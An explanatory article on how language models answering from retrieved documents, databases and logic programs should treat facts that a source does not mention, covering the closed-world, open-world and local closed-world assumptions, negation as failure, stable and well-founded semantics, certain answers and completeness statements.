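# Closed-world and open-world assumptions in language model reasoning over retrieved documents

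## What can it mean that a document does not mention a fact?

When a source does not mention a fact, a reader can treat it as false, which is the closed-world assumption (CWA), or as unknown, which is the open-world assumption (OWA). Logicians and database researchers have studied the difference since the 1970s. It now matters for language models because companies use them to answer questions from collections of documents.

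A purchasing manager might ask a system that searches the company's files whether any regulator has ever fined a certain supplier. The system finds five passages about the supplier: two contracts, a delivery report, a quality audit and a news item about a new factory. None of them mentions a fine. The system could answer "no", or it could answer that it can't tell from the files. The right answer depends on how much of the supplier's history the passages cover, which may not be clear from the passages.

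The manager's system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question after receiving passages from a document collection. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. In their system, a retriever searched for passages close in meaning to the question, and a generator wrote an answer from the question and those passages. They split Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words, and in training the generator used the top five or ten pieces for each question. Company systems can be larger. *Re:CAP*, a JPMorgan Chase study by Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), puts modern indexes at a hundred million passages or more. The model therefore receives only a tiny sample of the collection, chosen because it resembles the question, and that sample may not contain enough to answer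 it.

### Four reasons for the silence

Perhaps the document doesn't mention a fine because no regulator ever fined the supplier. People seldom write down what did not happen. In *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a survey of gaps in large collections of facts, Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) point out that the true negative statements about the world are practically endless, so nobody could store more than a few of them for each subject. We should therefore expect a document not to mention a fact that is false, but we should often expect the same when the fact is true.

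A regulator may have fined the supplier without the fine entering the company's files. Razniewski and colleagues list ordinary causes for such gaps: incomplete sources, documents that existed only on paper or that a web search couldn't reach, extraction software that missed things, and staff who ran out of time. Their sample entry for Marie Curie lists her Nobel Prize in Physics but omits the one in Chemistry. Gaps can also result from the habits of the people who keep the records. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* (Obeidat, Ud Din and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 88 patients on a hospital ward, 94.3% of the nurses' medication charts recorded an allergy status, but only 25.0% of the clinical notes did.

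The fine may also be in the files without the search having returned it. The notice might use the word "penalty", or name only the supplier's parent company. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, built three such systems and found that a document containing the answer can rank too low to be among the fixed number of top results that the software passes on. Asking for more results does not always help. Joshi and colleagues built an audit that lists the topics an answer already covers, writes new questions about topics that seem to be missing, and runs those questions through the same search engine. On a test collection of COVID-19 research, 21.2% of the relevant documents that the audit found lay outside the top 500 results of three search methods combined. Human annotators reviewed 123 of these documents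 and judged that 78.9% added information that the original answer lacked.

Finally, the search may find the right document while the relevant part of it never reaches the model. RAG systems split documents into pieces before indexing them, so the opening of the quality audit can arrive without the page on penalties. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. Barnett and colleagues describe a step that trims the retrieved material to fit, which sometimes discards the document with the answer. *Creating a Taxonomy for Retrieval Augmented Generation Applications* (2024) likewise lists limited context size as a reason a model may not receive everything the search found. Models can now take in much more text, but that does not change the size of the pieces a system sends, which may be only 100 words long.

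The model receives the same thing in all four situations, namely five passages without a fine in them. Only in the first is "no" a true answer. The remedies differ too. Another search, or a look at the full document, can recover a fine that the system missed or cut off, but no amount of searching will turn up a fine that nobody recorded. (Barnett and colleagues also saw models overlook an answer that was in the passages. That is a reading error, and the passages in that case were not silent at all.)

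### Three ways to read it

The closed-world reading treats any fact that the source neither contains nor implies as false, so the answer to the manager is "no". This is sensible when someone keeps the records complete. For example, a company's payroll database lists every employee, so a person who is not in it does not work for the company. But applying the same rule to the sample entry for Marie Curie leads to the wrong conclusion that she never won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

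On the open-world reading, a fact that the source neither states, denies nor implies is unknown, so the manager learns that the files do not answer the question. This rule is safer when the collection is incomplete, but Razniewski and colleagues observe that it can never produce a "no" from a collection that holds only positive statements. The payroll database, for example, could never show that a stranger is not an employee.

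The local closed-world assumption (LCWA) lies between the closed-world and open-world assumptions. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes it as open-world in general but closed-world for selected parts. A missing fact is false only if it concerns a topic on which the source is declared complete, and is otherwise unknown. If the company's files are complete for contracts but not for fines, a contract missing from them does not exist, but a missing fine may still exist. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies the idea to a software agent in a simulated household. The agent concludes that an object is not in a particular container only after it has inspected the container and received a complete list of the contents, and it draws no conclusion about the rest of the house.

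The three readings give these answers to the manager's question:

| What the evidence contains | Closed world | Open world | Local closed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of a fine | yes | yes | yes |
| An explicit statement that no regulator ever fined the supplier | no | no | no |
| No mention of fines, and no source declared complete for them | no | unknown | unknown |
| No mention of fines in a source declared complete for all fines | no | unknown | no |

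(The open-world column sets the declaration of completeness aside. Someone who takes the declaration as one more premise, and reasons from it, has in effect moved to the local reading.)

The readings differ only when the fact is missing. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026), a test of whether models follow a stated rule for missing facts, therefore checks first whether the query follows from the stated facts and rules, then whether the record explicitly denies it, and uses the assumption only if neither holds. Databases and logic programs have exact versions of these rules, but the informal ones are enough for the supplier example.

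"The documents do not mention a fine" is a statement about the documents, not the world. Concluding from it that there was no fine requires the further premise that the documents would have mentioned one. An explicit denial is different from silence. If the quality audit contains the sentence "No regulator has fined this company", a system can quote that claim, and a reader can ask who wrote it and how they knew. Fact-checking tests make the same distinction. In one that Lewis and colleagues used, a model labels a claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information either way.

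The difference between missing information and a negative answer can matter a lot in health records. The *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide* from HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging medical data, has one code for "no information about allergies" and another for "no known allergies". Oracle's *AllergyIntolerance REST Endpoints*, the documentation for software that fetches allergy records, makes the same distinction. It gives "no known allergies" its own code, while an empty result means that nobody asked. A program that reads an empty result as "no known allergies" therefore reports a negative answer to a question that nobody asked. Even the explicit code doesn't rule out an allergy, since the patient may have one that has not been discovered.

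### When "no" is justified, and the two ways to get it wrong

A justified negative is a "no" based on a fact's absence from evidence that completely covers the query scope. The query scope is the range of things, times and places the question asks about. Coverage describes the range of things the evidence reports on and whether it reports all of them.

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of test cases around this condition in *When Absence Is Evidence*. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with the words "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions show the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" if the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" if they come from the "highlights digest".

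A fact's absence from a complete source justifies a "no" only if the source covers the whole question. Suppose the manager's files include the environment agency's full register of fines since 2010, and the supplier is not in it. That justifies a "no" if the question is whether the agency has fined the supplier since 2010. But the manager asked whether any regulator has ever fined the supplier, and the register leaves the answer to that at "unknown".

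A "no" can be justified and still be false if the register is less complete than its keepers declare. A system that concludes from two contracts and a news item that the supplier has a clean history lacks that justification, though it may be right by luck. Whether a "no" is justified depends on the evidence behind it, so checking answers against the facts alone will not show whether a system reasons well about missing information.

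Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence justifies only "unknown", and it can cause serious harm when the missing fact is a drug allergy. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compared two record systems for 223 patients of a Madrid hospital who had drug allergies on file. The allergy appeared only in the hospital's system for 94 patients and only in the primary care system for 36. For five more, it appeared only in free-text notes, where automatic alerts may not pick it up. One patient with a history of hypersensitivity received amoxicillin and went into anaphylactic shock. The allergy was missing from the electronic record, so no alert appeared when the doctor prescribed the drug. No language model was involved, but an alert system that shows no warning when it finds no allergy treats an empty field much like a "no". A RAG assistant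 would make the same mistake if it searched one of the two systems and told a doctor "this patient has no drug allergies".

Under-closure is the opposite and usually less dramatic error: answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies "no". Suppose a city keeps a complete register of building permits, and a builder wants to start work at an address that is not in it. Because the register is complete, there is no permit and the work may not begin. An assistant that under-closes asks the builder for a copy of the permit instead, so the builder searches for a document that does not exist while the official waits for it. Belardinelli and colleagues test for this error with approvals to release software. When the complete record rules out a release, the correct action is to deny it, and they count every request for more information as an error. All three models that Min and colleagues tested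 made both errors, in proportions that varied with the model and the instructions.

Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. A system that never infers a "no" from absence avoids all over-closure, but it under-closes whenever a register is complete. Which error is worse depends on the use. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin would put up with many needless questions to avoid one false "no" about an allergy, while a permit office that must answer thousands of routine requests might reasonably accept some false "no" answers to avoid needless questions.

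Both errors differ from inventing an answer. The system would be inventing one if it told the manager that a regulator fined the supplier 40,000 euros in 2021 when no passage mentioned such a fine. An over-closed "no" can be harder to notice because it adds no event, date or sum, and nothing in the five passages contradicts it. The usual automatic checks may not help much. Joshi and colleagues note that popular evaluation tools score whether an answer is faithful to the retrieved passages and whether those passages are relevant, and that these scores do not measure what the search missed.

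However, the same gap in the evidence can lead to either kind of mistake. *Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 failures of a RAG system on questions that require several steps. The review attributed 29 failures to incomplete retrieval, which misled the model or left it guessing, and only six to hallucination, meaning that the model made things up. The questions all had real answers, so the count does not measure false "no"s, but it suggests that many wrong answers start with a failure to retrieve a needed passage.

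A model abstains when it declines to answer for any reason, such as low confidence, an ambiguous question, or a company rule against discussing suppliers. "Unknown", as used here, is an answer, meaning that the evidence neither establishes a fine nor rules one out, and it can be right or wrong. Belardinelli and colleagues make the same distinction, treating "unknown" as a label that follows from the stated rule rather than as a measure of general uncertainty. A model may have high confidence that the five passages leave the question open. Its answer could also tell the manager that a fine seems unlikely, based on general knowledge of the industry, provided it did not present this as something found in the files.

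## How do databases and logic programs turn a missing fact into "no"?

Databases routinely answer "no" when a fact is missing. So do logic programs, which are sets of facts and "if" rules that software uses to derive answers. Logicians have proposed several exact criteria for when a "no" follows from a missing fact. These criteria give the same answers for a plain list of facts, but different ones once the information contains an "or", a "not" or a circular definition.

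### Reiter's closed-world assumption

Reiter (1977) named the closed-world assumption and defined it exactly in *On Closed World Data Bases*. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, people conclude that the flight does not connect the two cities, but ordinary logic does not allow that conclusion. Reiter showed this with a table of four teachers and three students that lists four of the twelve possible pairs. Two teachers are not paired with student B, but asking who does not teach B under ordinary logic gives no names, because the table only states who teaches whom. To get the expected answer, someone would have to add the other eight pairs as negative facts.

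Reiter's solution was to add them by rule. A ground atom is a simple statement about named things, such as Direct(Vancouver, Toronto) for "there is a direct flight from Vancouver to Toronto". The rule adds the negation of every ground atom that the database does not entail, meaning every one that does not follow from its facts and rules:

closed database = DB ∪ {¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A}

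Here ¬ means "not", and DB ⊬ A means there is no proof of A from the database. The closed-world answers are whatever follows from this larger set by ordinary logic.

Take a database with two direct flights, from Vancouver to Toronto and from Toronto to Paris. It also has two rules. There is a trip from x to y if there is a direct flight from x to y, and there is a trip from x to z if there is a direct flight from x to some y and a trip from y to z. The closed-world answers are:

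| From | To | Direct flight? | Trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | Toronto | yes, listed | yes, derived |
| Toronto | Paris | yes, listed | yes, derived |
| Vancouver | Paris | no, assumed | yes, derived |
| Toronto | Vancouver | no, assumed | no, assumed |
| Paris | Toronto | no, assumed | no, assumed |
| Paris | Vancouver | no, assumed | no, assumed |

The row for Vancouver to Paris shows why the definition mentions proof and not just listing. The database lists neither a direct flight nor a trip between these cities, but the trip can be proved using the rules, so only the direct flight gets a "no".

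Reiter showed that the software can answer closed-world queries with positive lookups and a few set operations, without storing the added negations. To find out who does not teach B, it takes the list of all teachers and removes those who teach B. This requires a complete list of teachers as well as a complete list of who teaches whom. If nobody entered a fifth teacher, that teacher will be missing from the answer.

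Under this rule, every ground atom in the closed database is either true or false, never unknown. Reiter stated that this assumes complete knowledge of the subject. If we did not know whether a certain teacher taught student C, we could not leave that pair out, because the rule would make it false. Reiter thought that most applications met this condition, which is plausible for the paper's examples of flight schedules and parts inventories, but not for five passages about a supplier.

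### Why "A or B" causes a contradiction

Suppose the airline's database also records that flight 12 lands in Paris or Lyon, without specifying which. Neither destination follows from the database, so the rule adds that the flight does not land in Paris and that it does not land in Lyon. Together, these additions contradict the original record. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the flight lands in Toulouse. Ordinary documents contain many either-or statements, such as an audit noting that either the environment agency or the tax office has opened a case.

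Reiter identified a large class of databases, called Horn databases, that avoid the problem. They contain only facts, rules of the form "C if A and B", and prohibitions such as "not both A and B", so no statement in them has an "or" between two positive claims. Reiter proved that a consistent Horn database stays consistent when the closed-world assumption is added.

To see why, call every atom that the database entails true and every other atom false. This assignment makes all the added negations true, so we only need to check that it also makes the database true:

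- The facts are true because the database entails them.
- If all the conditions of a rule are true, the database entails its conclusion, so the conclusion is true as well. If some condition is false, the rule does not apply.
- If everything that a prohibition forbids were true together, the database would entail all of it, and would have been inconsistent from the start.

With "Paris or Lyon" the check fails, because the database entails neither city and the assignment makes both false.

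A later repair, the generalised closed-world assumption, handles the "or" more cautiously. Under it, an atom counts as false only if it is false in every minimal model. A minimal model is a set of true atoms that satisfies the database but would no longer do so if we removed any of them. In one minimal model flight 12 lands only in Paris, and in the other it lands only in Lyon. Paris and Lyon are therefore both undecided, while the answer for Toulouse is still "no".

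Reiter also proved that deleting every prohibition, including plain denials, from a consistent Horn database leaves the closed-world answers unchanged. The database therefore gives the same answer for a supplier whose audit states that no regulator has fined it as for one whose files never mention fines, even though the difference between denial and silence matters greatly for allergy records.

### Clark's negation as failure

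Reiter's definition requires knowing that no proof exists, which can be impossible to establish, so a practical system needs a test it can finish. In their survey *Logic Programming and Negation*, Apt and Bol (1994) point out that no general procedure can decide whether a logic program proves a given atom, even if the program contains no negation.

*Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) proposed inferring "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The search for a proof has to end, which is why logicians call this finite failure. Suppose a user asks whether there is a trip from Paris to Toronto. The software looks for a direct flight and finds none. It then looks for a direct flight from Paris to anywhere else, from which the trip might continue, and finds none. There is nothing left to try, so it answers "no".

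If there is also a return flight from Toronto to Vancouver, a simple search can loop forever. When asked whether there is a trip from Vancouver to Toulouse, a city with no flights, the software finds no direct flight and tries going through Toronto. From there it can continue to Paris, which is a dead end, or go back to Vancouver, where it starts the same search again, so it never returns "no". Under Reiter's rule the answer is still "no", because no proof of the trip exists.

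Questions with a blank cause a different problem. Apt and Bol discuss a program with the fact "0 is zero" and the rule "x is positive if x is not zero". Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, correctly answers "yes" when asked whether 5 is positive. But when asked whether anything is positive, it tries to prove "x is zero", succeeds with 0, and concludes that nothing is positive. Clark avoided this by testing a "not" condition only after the search has filled in its blanks.

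Clark also explained what a "no" from a failed search means. A person who lists two direct flights usually means that there are no others. The completion of a program makes this explicit. For each predicate, such as Direct, we collect all the facts and rules that could establish it, join them with "or", and replace "if" with "if and only if":

Direct(x, y) if and only if (x = Vancouver and y = Toronto) or (x = Toronto and y = Paris)

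If a predicate has no facts or rules at all, its completion makes it false, as Poole, Mackworth and Goebel note in *Computational Intelligence*. The completion also includes axioms that make different names refer to different things. Ordinary logic can then prove that there is no direct flight from Vancouver to Paris, because that pair matches neither alternative in the completion.

The axioms about names are harmless for cities but risky for company files, where one supplier may appear under its own name, a brand name and its parent company's name. A program that treats these names as three companies could report that the supplier has no fines when a fine is recorded under the parent's name.

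Clark proved that every "no" from finite failure follows from the program's completion, which reads its rules as "if and only if" statements. Jaffar et al. (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for Horn programs, that if the completion implies "not A", the search for A fails finitely.

### Two small programs that separate Reiter from Clark

Shepherdson's *Negation as Failure* (1984) compared Clark's completion with Reiter's closed-world assumption. Two programs of one rule each show that the completion and the assumption differ.

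In the program "p if p", p does not follow, so Reiter's rule makes it false. Clark's completion of the program is "p if and only if p", which holds whether p is true or false, so it leaves p undecided. The search does not settle p either, because proving p requires proving p. Likewise, the completed flight program allows a world in which Vancouver has a trip to Toulouse because Toronto has one, and Toronto has one because Vancouver does.

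Clark's and Reiter's accounts give different results for the program "p if not q". Ordinary logic treats it as equivalent to "p or q", from which neither p nor q follows. Reiter's rule therefore adds both negations, which contradict "p or q", as with Paris and Lyon. In Clark's completion, q is false because no fact or rule could establish it, so p is true.

Clark's answer depends on the direction of the rule. *Minimum Model Semantics for Logic Programs with Negation-as-Failure* gives the example of a person who is either tired or working. Under the rule "works if not tired", the person works and is not tired. Under the rule "tired if not works", the person is tired and does not work. The two rules are equivalent in ordinary logic, but they give opposite results under negation as failure, which treats any statement without a rule of its own as false.

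### Stable models

Clark's completion fails on the program "p if not p", which it turns into the contradiction "p if and only if not p". In *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), Gelfond and Lifschitz proposed a different account for programs with circular negation. Their method is to guess which atoms are true, use the guess to remove every "not", and check whether the remaining rules produce exactly the guessed atoms.

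Call the guess M. We simplify the program in two steps:

1. Delete every rule that has a condition "not B" where B is in M. According to the guess B is true, so the rule can't apply.
2. Delete all the remaining "not" conditions. According to the guess they are satisfied.

The simplified program is called the reduct. It contains no negation, so it has a single smallest set of consequences. If that set is M, then M is a stable model.

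Consider a company with two offices and two defaults. The north office holds a certain file if the south office does not (p if not q), and the south office holds it if the north office does not (q if not p). There are four possible guesses:

| Guess M | Reduct | What follows from the reduct | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither p nor q | p, q | p and q | no |
| p | p | p | yes |
| q | q | q | yes |
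| both p and q | no rules | nothing | no |

If we guess that only p is true, the first step deletes "q if not p". The second step removes the condition from "p if not q", which leaves p as a plain fact. Only p follows, which matches the guess. If we guess that neither is true, both rules lose their conditions, so p and q both follow, which contradicts the guess.

This program therefore has two stable models, one with the file in the north office and one with it in the south office. Because the rules are symmetrical, Gelfond and Lifschitz saw no reasonable way to choose between them. They applied their semantics only to programs with exactly one stable model. The program "p if not p" has no stable model, because p follows if we guess that it is false, and if we guess that it is true, the reduct is empty and p does not follow.

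Programmers later used programs with several stable models in answer set programming, where they write a puzzle or a scheduling problem as a program and each stable model is one solution. A system that answers questions from such a program can use cautious reasoning, which accepts only what holds in every stable model. It would then leave open which office has the file but still conclude that one of them does.

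### Well-founded semantics and the value "undefined"

Van Gelder, Ross and Schlipf (1991), in *The well-founded semantics for general logic programs*, gave each program a single model in which every atom is true, false or undefined. To compute it, we start with an empty list of true atoms and an empty list of false atoms. We add an atom to the true list when the two lists already satisfy all the conditions of some rule for it. We add a group of atoms to the false list when the group is unfounded, which means that every rule for every member either has a condition that already fails or requires some member of the group to be true. We repeat this until neither list grows. Atoms on neither list are undefined.

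In "p if p", the only rule for p needs p itself, so p is unfounded and therefore false. The trips to Toulouse are false for the same reason, since they are supported only by one another. In the two-office program, we can make p true only after q is on the false list, and we can make q true only after p is on it. Neither atom is unfounded, because each depends on the other being absent rather than on its being true, so both remain undefined.

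A simple game gives "undefined" a natural meaning. In an example from Baumgartner's *The Well-Founded Model*, a player wins from a position if some move leads to a position from which the opponent does not win. The only moves are from c to d, from a to b, and from b to a. A player at d cannot move, so d is not a win and c is. Players at a and b can only move back and forth forever. The well-founded model leaves both positions undefined, which fits a draw. The program also has two stable models, each of which makes either a or b a win and the other not, although neither player can force a win.

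The well-founded model can leave a statement undefined even when it is true in every stable model. For example, we could add two rules to the office program, so that the company has the file if the north office holds it or if the south office does. "The company has the file" is then true in both stable models but undefined in the well-founded model, because its computation doesn't include reasoning by cases. However, the well-founded model is much faster to compute. For a program without variables, the time grows at most polynomially with the program's size, whereas deciding whether such a program has any stable model is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

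The four accounts treat the small programs as follows:

| Program | Reiter's CWA | Clark's completion | Stable models | Well-founded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p if p | p false | p not settled | p false | p false |
| p if not q | contradiction | p true, q false | p true, q false | p true, q false |
| p if not p | p true | contradiction | none | p undefined |
| p if not q; q if not p | contradiction | exactly one is true, but not settled which | two: p alone, q alone | both undefined |

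(Reiter's rule makes p true in the third program because ordinary logic treats "p if not p" as equivalent to p.)

"Undefined" appears only when a program contains a loop through "not", so it is different from the "unknown" of the open-world assumption. If we wrote the manager's files as a logic program with no fact or rule about fines, the fine would be false under all four semantics, including the well-founded one. They differ on how to reason with "not", but they all assume that what the program cannot establish is false. To represent incomplete files, we need to distinguish "not proved" from "proved false".

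### Default negation and strong negation

Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, described the inability to deal directly with incomplete information as an important limitation of traditional logic programming. They kept default negation, written "not p", which holds when the program cannot prove p, and added strong negation, written "¬p", which holds only when the program proves that p is false. They called the new kind classical negation, and *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (2019) traces the names "explicit" and "strong" to related work. Strong negation is weaker than negation in classical logic in one respect, because a program may prove neither p nor ¬p.

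The standard example is a bus at a railway crossing, which may cross if no train is approaching. We can write this in two ways:

- cross if not train
- cross if ¬train

With default negation, a bus crosses the railway track whenever its driver has no evidence of a train. With strong negation, it crosses only if the driver has evidence that the track is clear. The two rules agree when the sensors report either a train or a clear track, but when the sensors report nothing, only the default rule lets the bus cross. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) points out that the sensors may report nothing because there is no train or because they are broken.

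With both negations, a program can also treat missing evidence as a separate case. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) gives three rules for a traveller at the crossing: cross if there is evidence that no train is coming, wait if there is evidence that one is, and listen if there is neither ("not train and not ¬train"). In these cases, the answers to "Is a train coming?" are "no", "yes" and "unknown", respectively, and listening is equivalent to running another search.

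The same paper shows that removing a fact is different from denying it. Once a train has passed, the update should remove the fact "train" from the program and add nothing, so that the traveller listens again. If the update adds "¬train", the traveller crosses at once and may be hit by another train. Similarly, deleting a mistaken report of a fine from a company's files does not establish that no regulator ever fined the supplier.

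### Closing one predicate at a time

The two negations together let a programmer apply the closed-world assumption to some predicates and not to others. This takes one rule:

¬Contract(x) if not Contract(x)

If the program cannot prove that x is a contract with the supplier, the rule lets it conclude that x is not one. If the program has no such rule for fines, a missing fine stays unknown, as the local closed-world assumption requires. The logic does not check whether the contract files are complete, so someone has to know that they are before writing the rule.

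The rule can also have conditions. *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming* gives a variant of the crossing in which the program concludes that there is no train if there is no evidence of one and the driver is wearing glasses. If the driver isn't wearing glasses, not seeing a train doesn't show that there isn't one, so the bus waits. For the supplier, a programmer could write a rule that the environment agency did not fine the company if the program cannot prove a fine and somebody has searched the agency's complete register.

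### Why a new document can withdraw a "no"

Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Inferences from missing facts are not monotonic. In an example from Apt and Bol, negation as failure, the completion and the closed-world assumption all yield "not p" from the program "p if q". If we add the fact q, then p follows and "not p" no longer does.

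Adding a fact can also overturn a "yes" that depends on a "no". Brass (2017), in *Logic Programming and Deductive Databases*, describes a library where a book is available if nobody has borrowed it. The catalogue contains a book by Lloyd, and the list of loans mentions only a different book. With negation as failure, a program can conclude from the missing loan that nobody has borrowed Lloyd's book, and therefore that it is available. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this conclusion, because the list does not state that the book is not on loan. If a librarian then enters a loan of Lloyd's book, the program can no longer conclude that the book is not borrowed or that it is available.

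Apt and Bol separate two situations in which people treat a missing fact as false. In the first, the information is complete. Leaving a departure out of a timetable is a short way of recording that there isn't one, so a new entry means that the service has changed or that the timetable contained an error. In the second, the information is incomplete and people jump to a conclusion. Told that Tweety is a bird, they conclude that it can fly, and they take this back when they learn that it is a penguin. A RAG system that answers "no" because five passages do not mention a fine is also jumping to a conclusion, since a sixth passage could overturn the answer without any change in the supplier's history.

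New evidence overturns an inferred "no" more easily than an explicit denial. Suppose the quality audit includes a statement that no regulator has fined the supplier, and someone then finds a notice of a fine. The two documents contradict each other, and somebody has to decide which to believe. If the "no" came only from a closing rule, there is no contradiction. The rule applies only when the program cannot prove a fine, so it no longer applies once the notice is in the files.

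A new document can also withdraw a "no" without mentioning a fine at all. A careful programmer might write the closing rule with an exception:

¬Fine if not Fine and not Gap

Here "Gap" means that the register has lost some of its entries. As long as the program can prove neither a fine nor a gap, it answers "no". If a memo then shows that the register lost its entries for 2015, the rule stops applying. The program can now prove neither that there was a fine nor that there wasn't, so its answer changes from "no" to "unknown".

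## How can a source be complete about some things and not others?

A programmer who writes a closing rule has to know which facts the source records completely. This is feasible for one company's contracts but much harder for a knowledge base, a large collection of machine-readable facts about the world. Wikidata, which volunteers edit, holds millions of facts, but *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) reported that it named a father for only 2% of the people in it. DBpedia, another knowledge base, contained 6 of the 35 winners of the Dijkstra Prize, an award in computer science.

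Reiter's closed-world assumption would imply that 98% of the people in Wikidata have no father. But some parts of Wikidata are complete. It lists all three astronauts of Apollo 11, as Darari, Razniewski and colleagues point out, though nothing in it records that the list is complete. To use that list to rule out a fourth astronaut, a reader needs a way to state that the list is closed while the rest of Wikidata stays open.

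### Certain answers

An incomplete database is compatible with many different states of the world. A completion of a database D is any complete database D′ that is consistent with D. The certain answers to a question Q are those that hold in every completion:

cert(Q, D) = ⋂ { Q(D′) : D′ is a completion of D }

Here Q(D′) is the set of answers to Q in D′, and ⋂ keeps only the answers that appear in every such set. An answer is possible if it appears in at least one set. For a yes-or-no question about a fact, the answer is "yes" if the fact is true in every completion, "no" if it is true in none, and "unknown" otherwise.

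This definition explains why an open-world source that holds only positive facts never yields a certain "no". Under the open-world assumption, every database that contains the source D is a completion of D. If D contains a fact A, then A is true in every completion. If D does not contain A, then A is unknown, because D itself is a completion in which A is false, and D with A added is a completion in which A is true. A is therefore never false in every completion, as a certain "no" would require.

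Questions that contain a "not" have the same problem. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of asking which Nobel Peace Prize winners are not US citizens. No winner is a certain answer, because for each one, some possible completion of the data adds US citizenship.

To get a "no", we need a further premise that rules out some completions. If everyone has exactly one birthplace and the source lists Warsaw as Marie Curie's, no completion can put her birth in Paris. A declaration of completeness similarly rules out every completion that adds to the declared part.

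Certain answers are the standard way to query incomplete databases, but Libkin argues in *Certain Answers as Objects and Knowledge* that using this one definition for every question can give counterintuitive or wrong results. The definition can lose information. If we know only that the flight lands in Paris or Lyon, neither city is a certain answer to "Where does the flight land?", so the list of certain answers is empty.

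### Declaring which part is complete

Motro (1986) objected that people always make the closed-world assumption about a whole database, which is often unrealistic. Motro proposed storing completeness information alongside the data to describe the parts for which the assumption is correct.

A partly complete database can still answer some questions completely. Under the test in Levy (1996), *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases*, an answer is complete if inserting the missing entries could not change it. Suppose a film database is complete for all films after 1965. A list of the films that a director made in the 1970s passes the test, because any missing film dates from 1965 or earlier. A list of all the director's films fails. A list of directors whose first film came out after 1965 also fails, because a missing older film could remove a name from it.

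Denecker, Cortés-Calabuig and colleagues, in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of a Theory for Locally Closed Databases*, write a local closed-world assumption as

LCWA(P(x), Ψ(x))

where P is the kind of fact in question and Ψ is a condition that they call the "window of expertise". The expression means that, for every x, if Ψ(x) and P(x) are both true in the world, then P(x) is in the database. Levy's film example becomes LCWA(Movie(title, director, year), year > 1965).

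Their main example is a computer science department's phone list. It contains every number of the department's own members, but may lack numbers of outside collaborators. The window is therefore "x belongs to computer science", and the list gives these answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is 5985625 a number of Bart Delvaux? | yes | the list contains it |
| Is 3962836 a number of Bart Delvaux? | no | Delvaux is in computer science, and the list gives only another number |
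| Is 3212445 a number of Lien Desmet? | unknown | Desmet is in philosophy, and may have more numbers than the two on the list |
| Does David Finner have a phone? | unknown | Finner is in biology, and the list has no number for him |

If the window condition always holds, every missing fact of that kind is false, as under the closed-world assumption. If it never holds, no fact can be judged false just because it is missing, as under the open-world assumption.

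Denecker and colleagues also allow one assumption to cover several databases together, so that a fact within the window is false only if none of the databases contains it. For example, the registers of all the regulators might together show that no regulator has fined a supplier.

Working out the exact answers can take too long, because the number of completions grows exponentially. The faster method that Denecker and colleagues propose may miss some answers that are certain and keep some possible answers that it should have excluded. It can therefore return "unknown" when the declarations justify "no", but it returns "no" only when they justify it.

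### Agents that find out what they know completely

A software agent can establish where its information is complete if it knows what its actions reveal. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) built an agent that carried out tasks on a Unix computer. It stored facts separately from statements about where those facts were complete. For example, the command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory, so if it returned two files, the agent recorded both and noted that the directory contained no others.

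To answer a question about a fact, the agent followed three steps:

1. If the fact is in the first store, return the recorded value, true or false.
2. If it is not there but the second store shows that the agent has complete information on the matter, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

The agent's knowledge could also become incomplete. Suppose it knew the length of every file in a directory. If it compressed one of the files, it no longer knew that file's length, and if it moved a new file in, it might not know the new file's length. Moving a file out left its knowledge complete, because it still knew the lengths of the rest. Other programs could also change the files, so the agent attached expiry times to its beliefs.

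One benefit of knowing what a source covers completely is that an agent can tell when to stop searching. Golden and colleagues describe a search for an Alaska Airlines flight from Seattle to San Francisco for less than $80. The agent contacts the airline and finds no such fare. If it knows that the airline provides information on all its own flights, it can stop. Otherwise, it has to try the travel agencies, and may contact the same agency several times because that agency is listed in several phone directories.

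### Completeness statements for web data

In May 2013, the film site IMDb marked its cast and crew list for *Reservoir Dogs* as "verified as complete". People can use such a note, but a program that answers questions from many websites cannot easily interpret it. Darari, Nutt and colleagues therefore designed a machine-readable version for RDF, a standard format for publishing facts on the web, in *Completeness Statements about RDF Data Sources and Their Use for Query Answering*. They write Compl(P₁ | P₂) to mean that a source contains every fact of the form P₁ about things that meet the condition P₂. For instance, a source can be complete for the actors in films that Quentin Tarantino directed.

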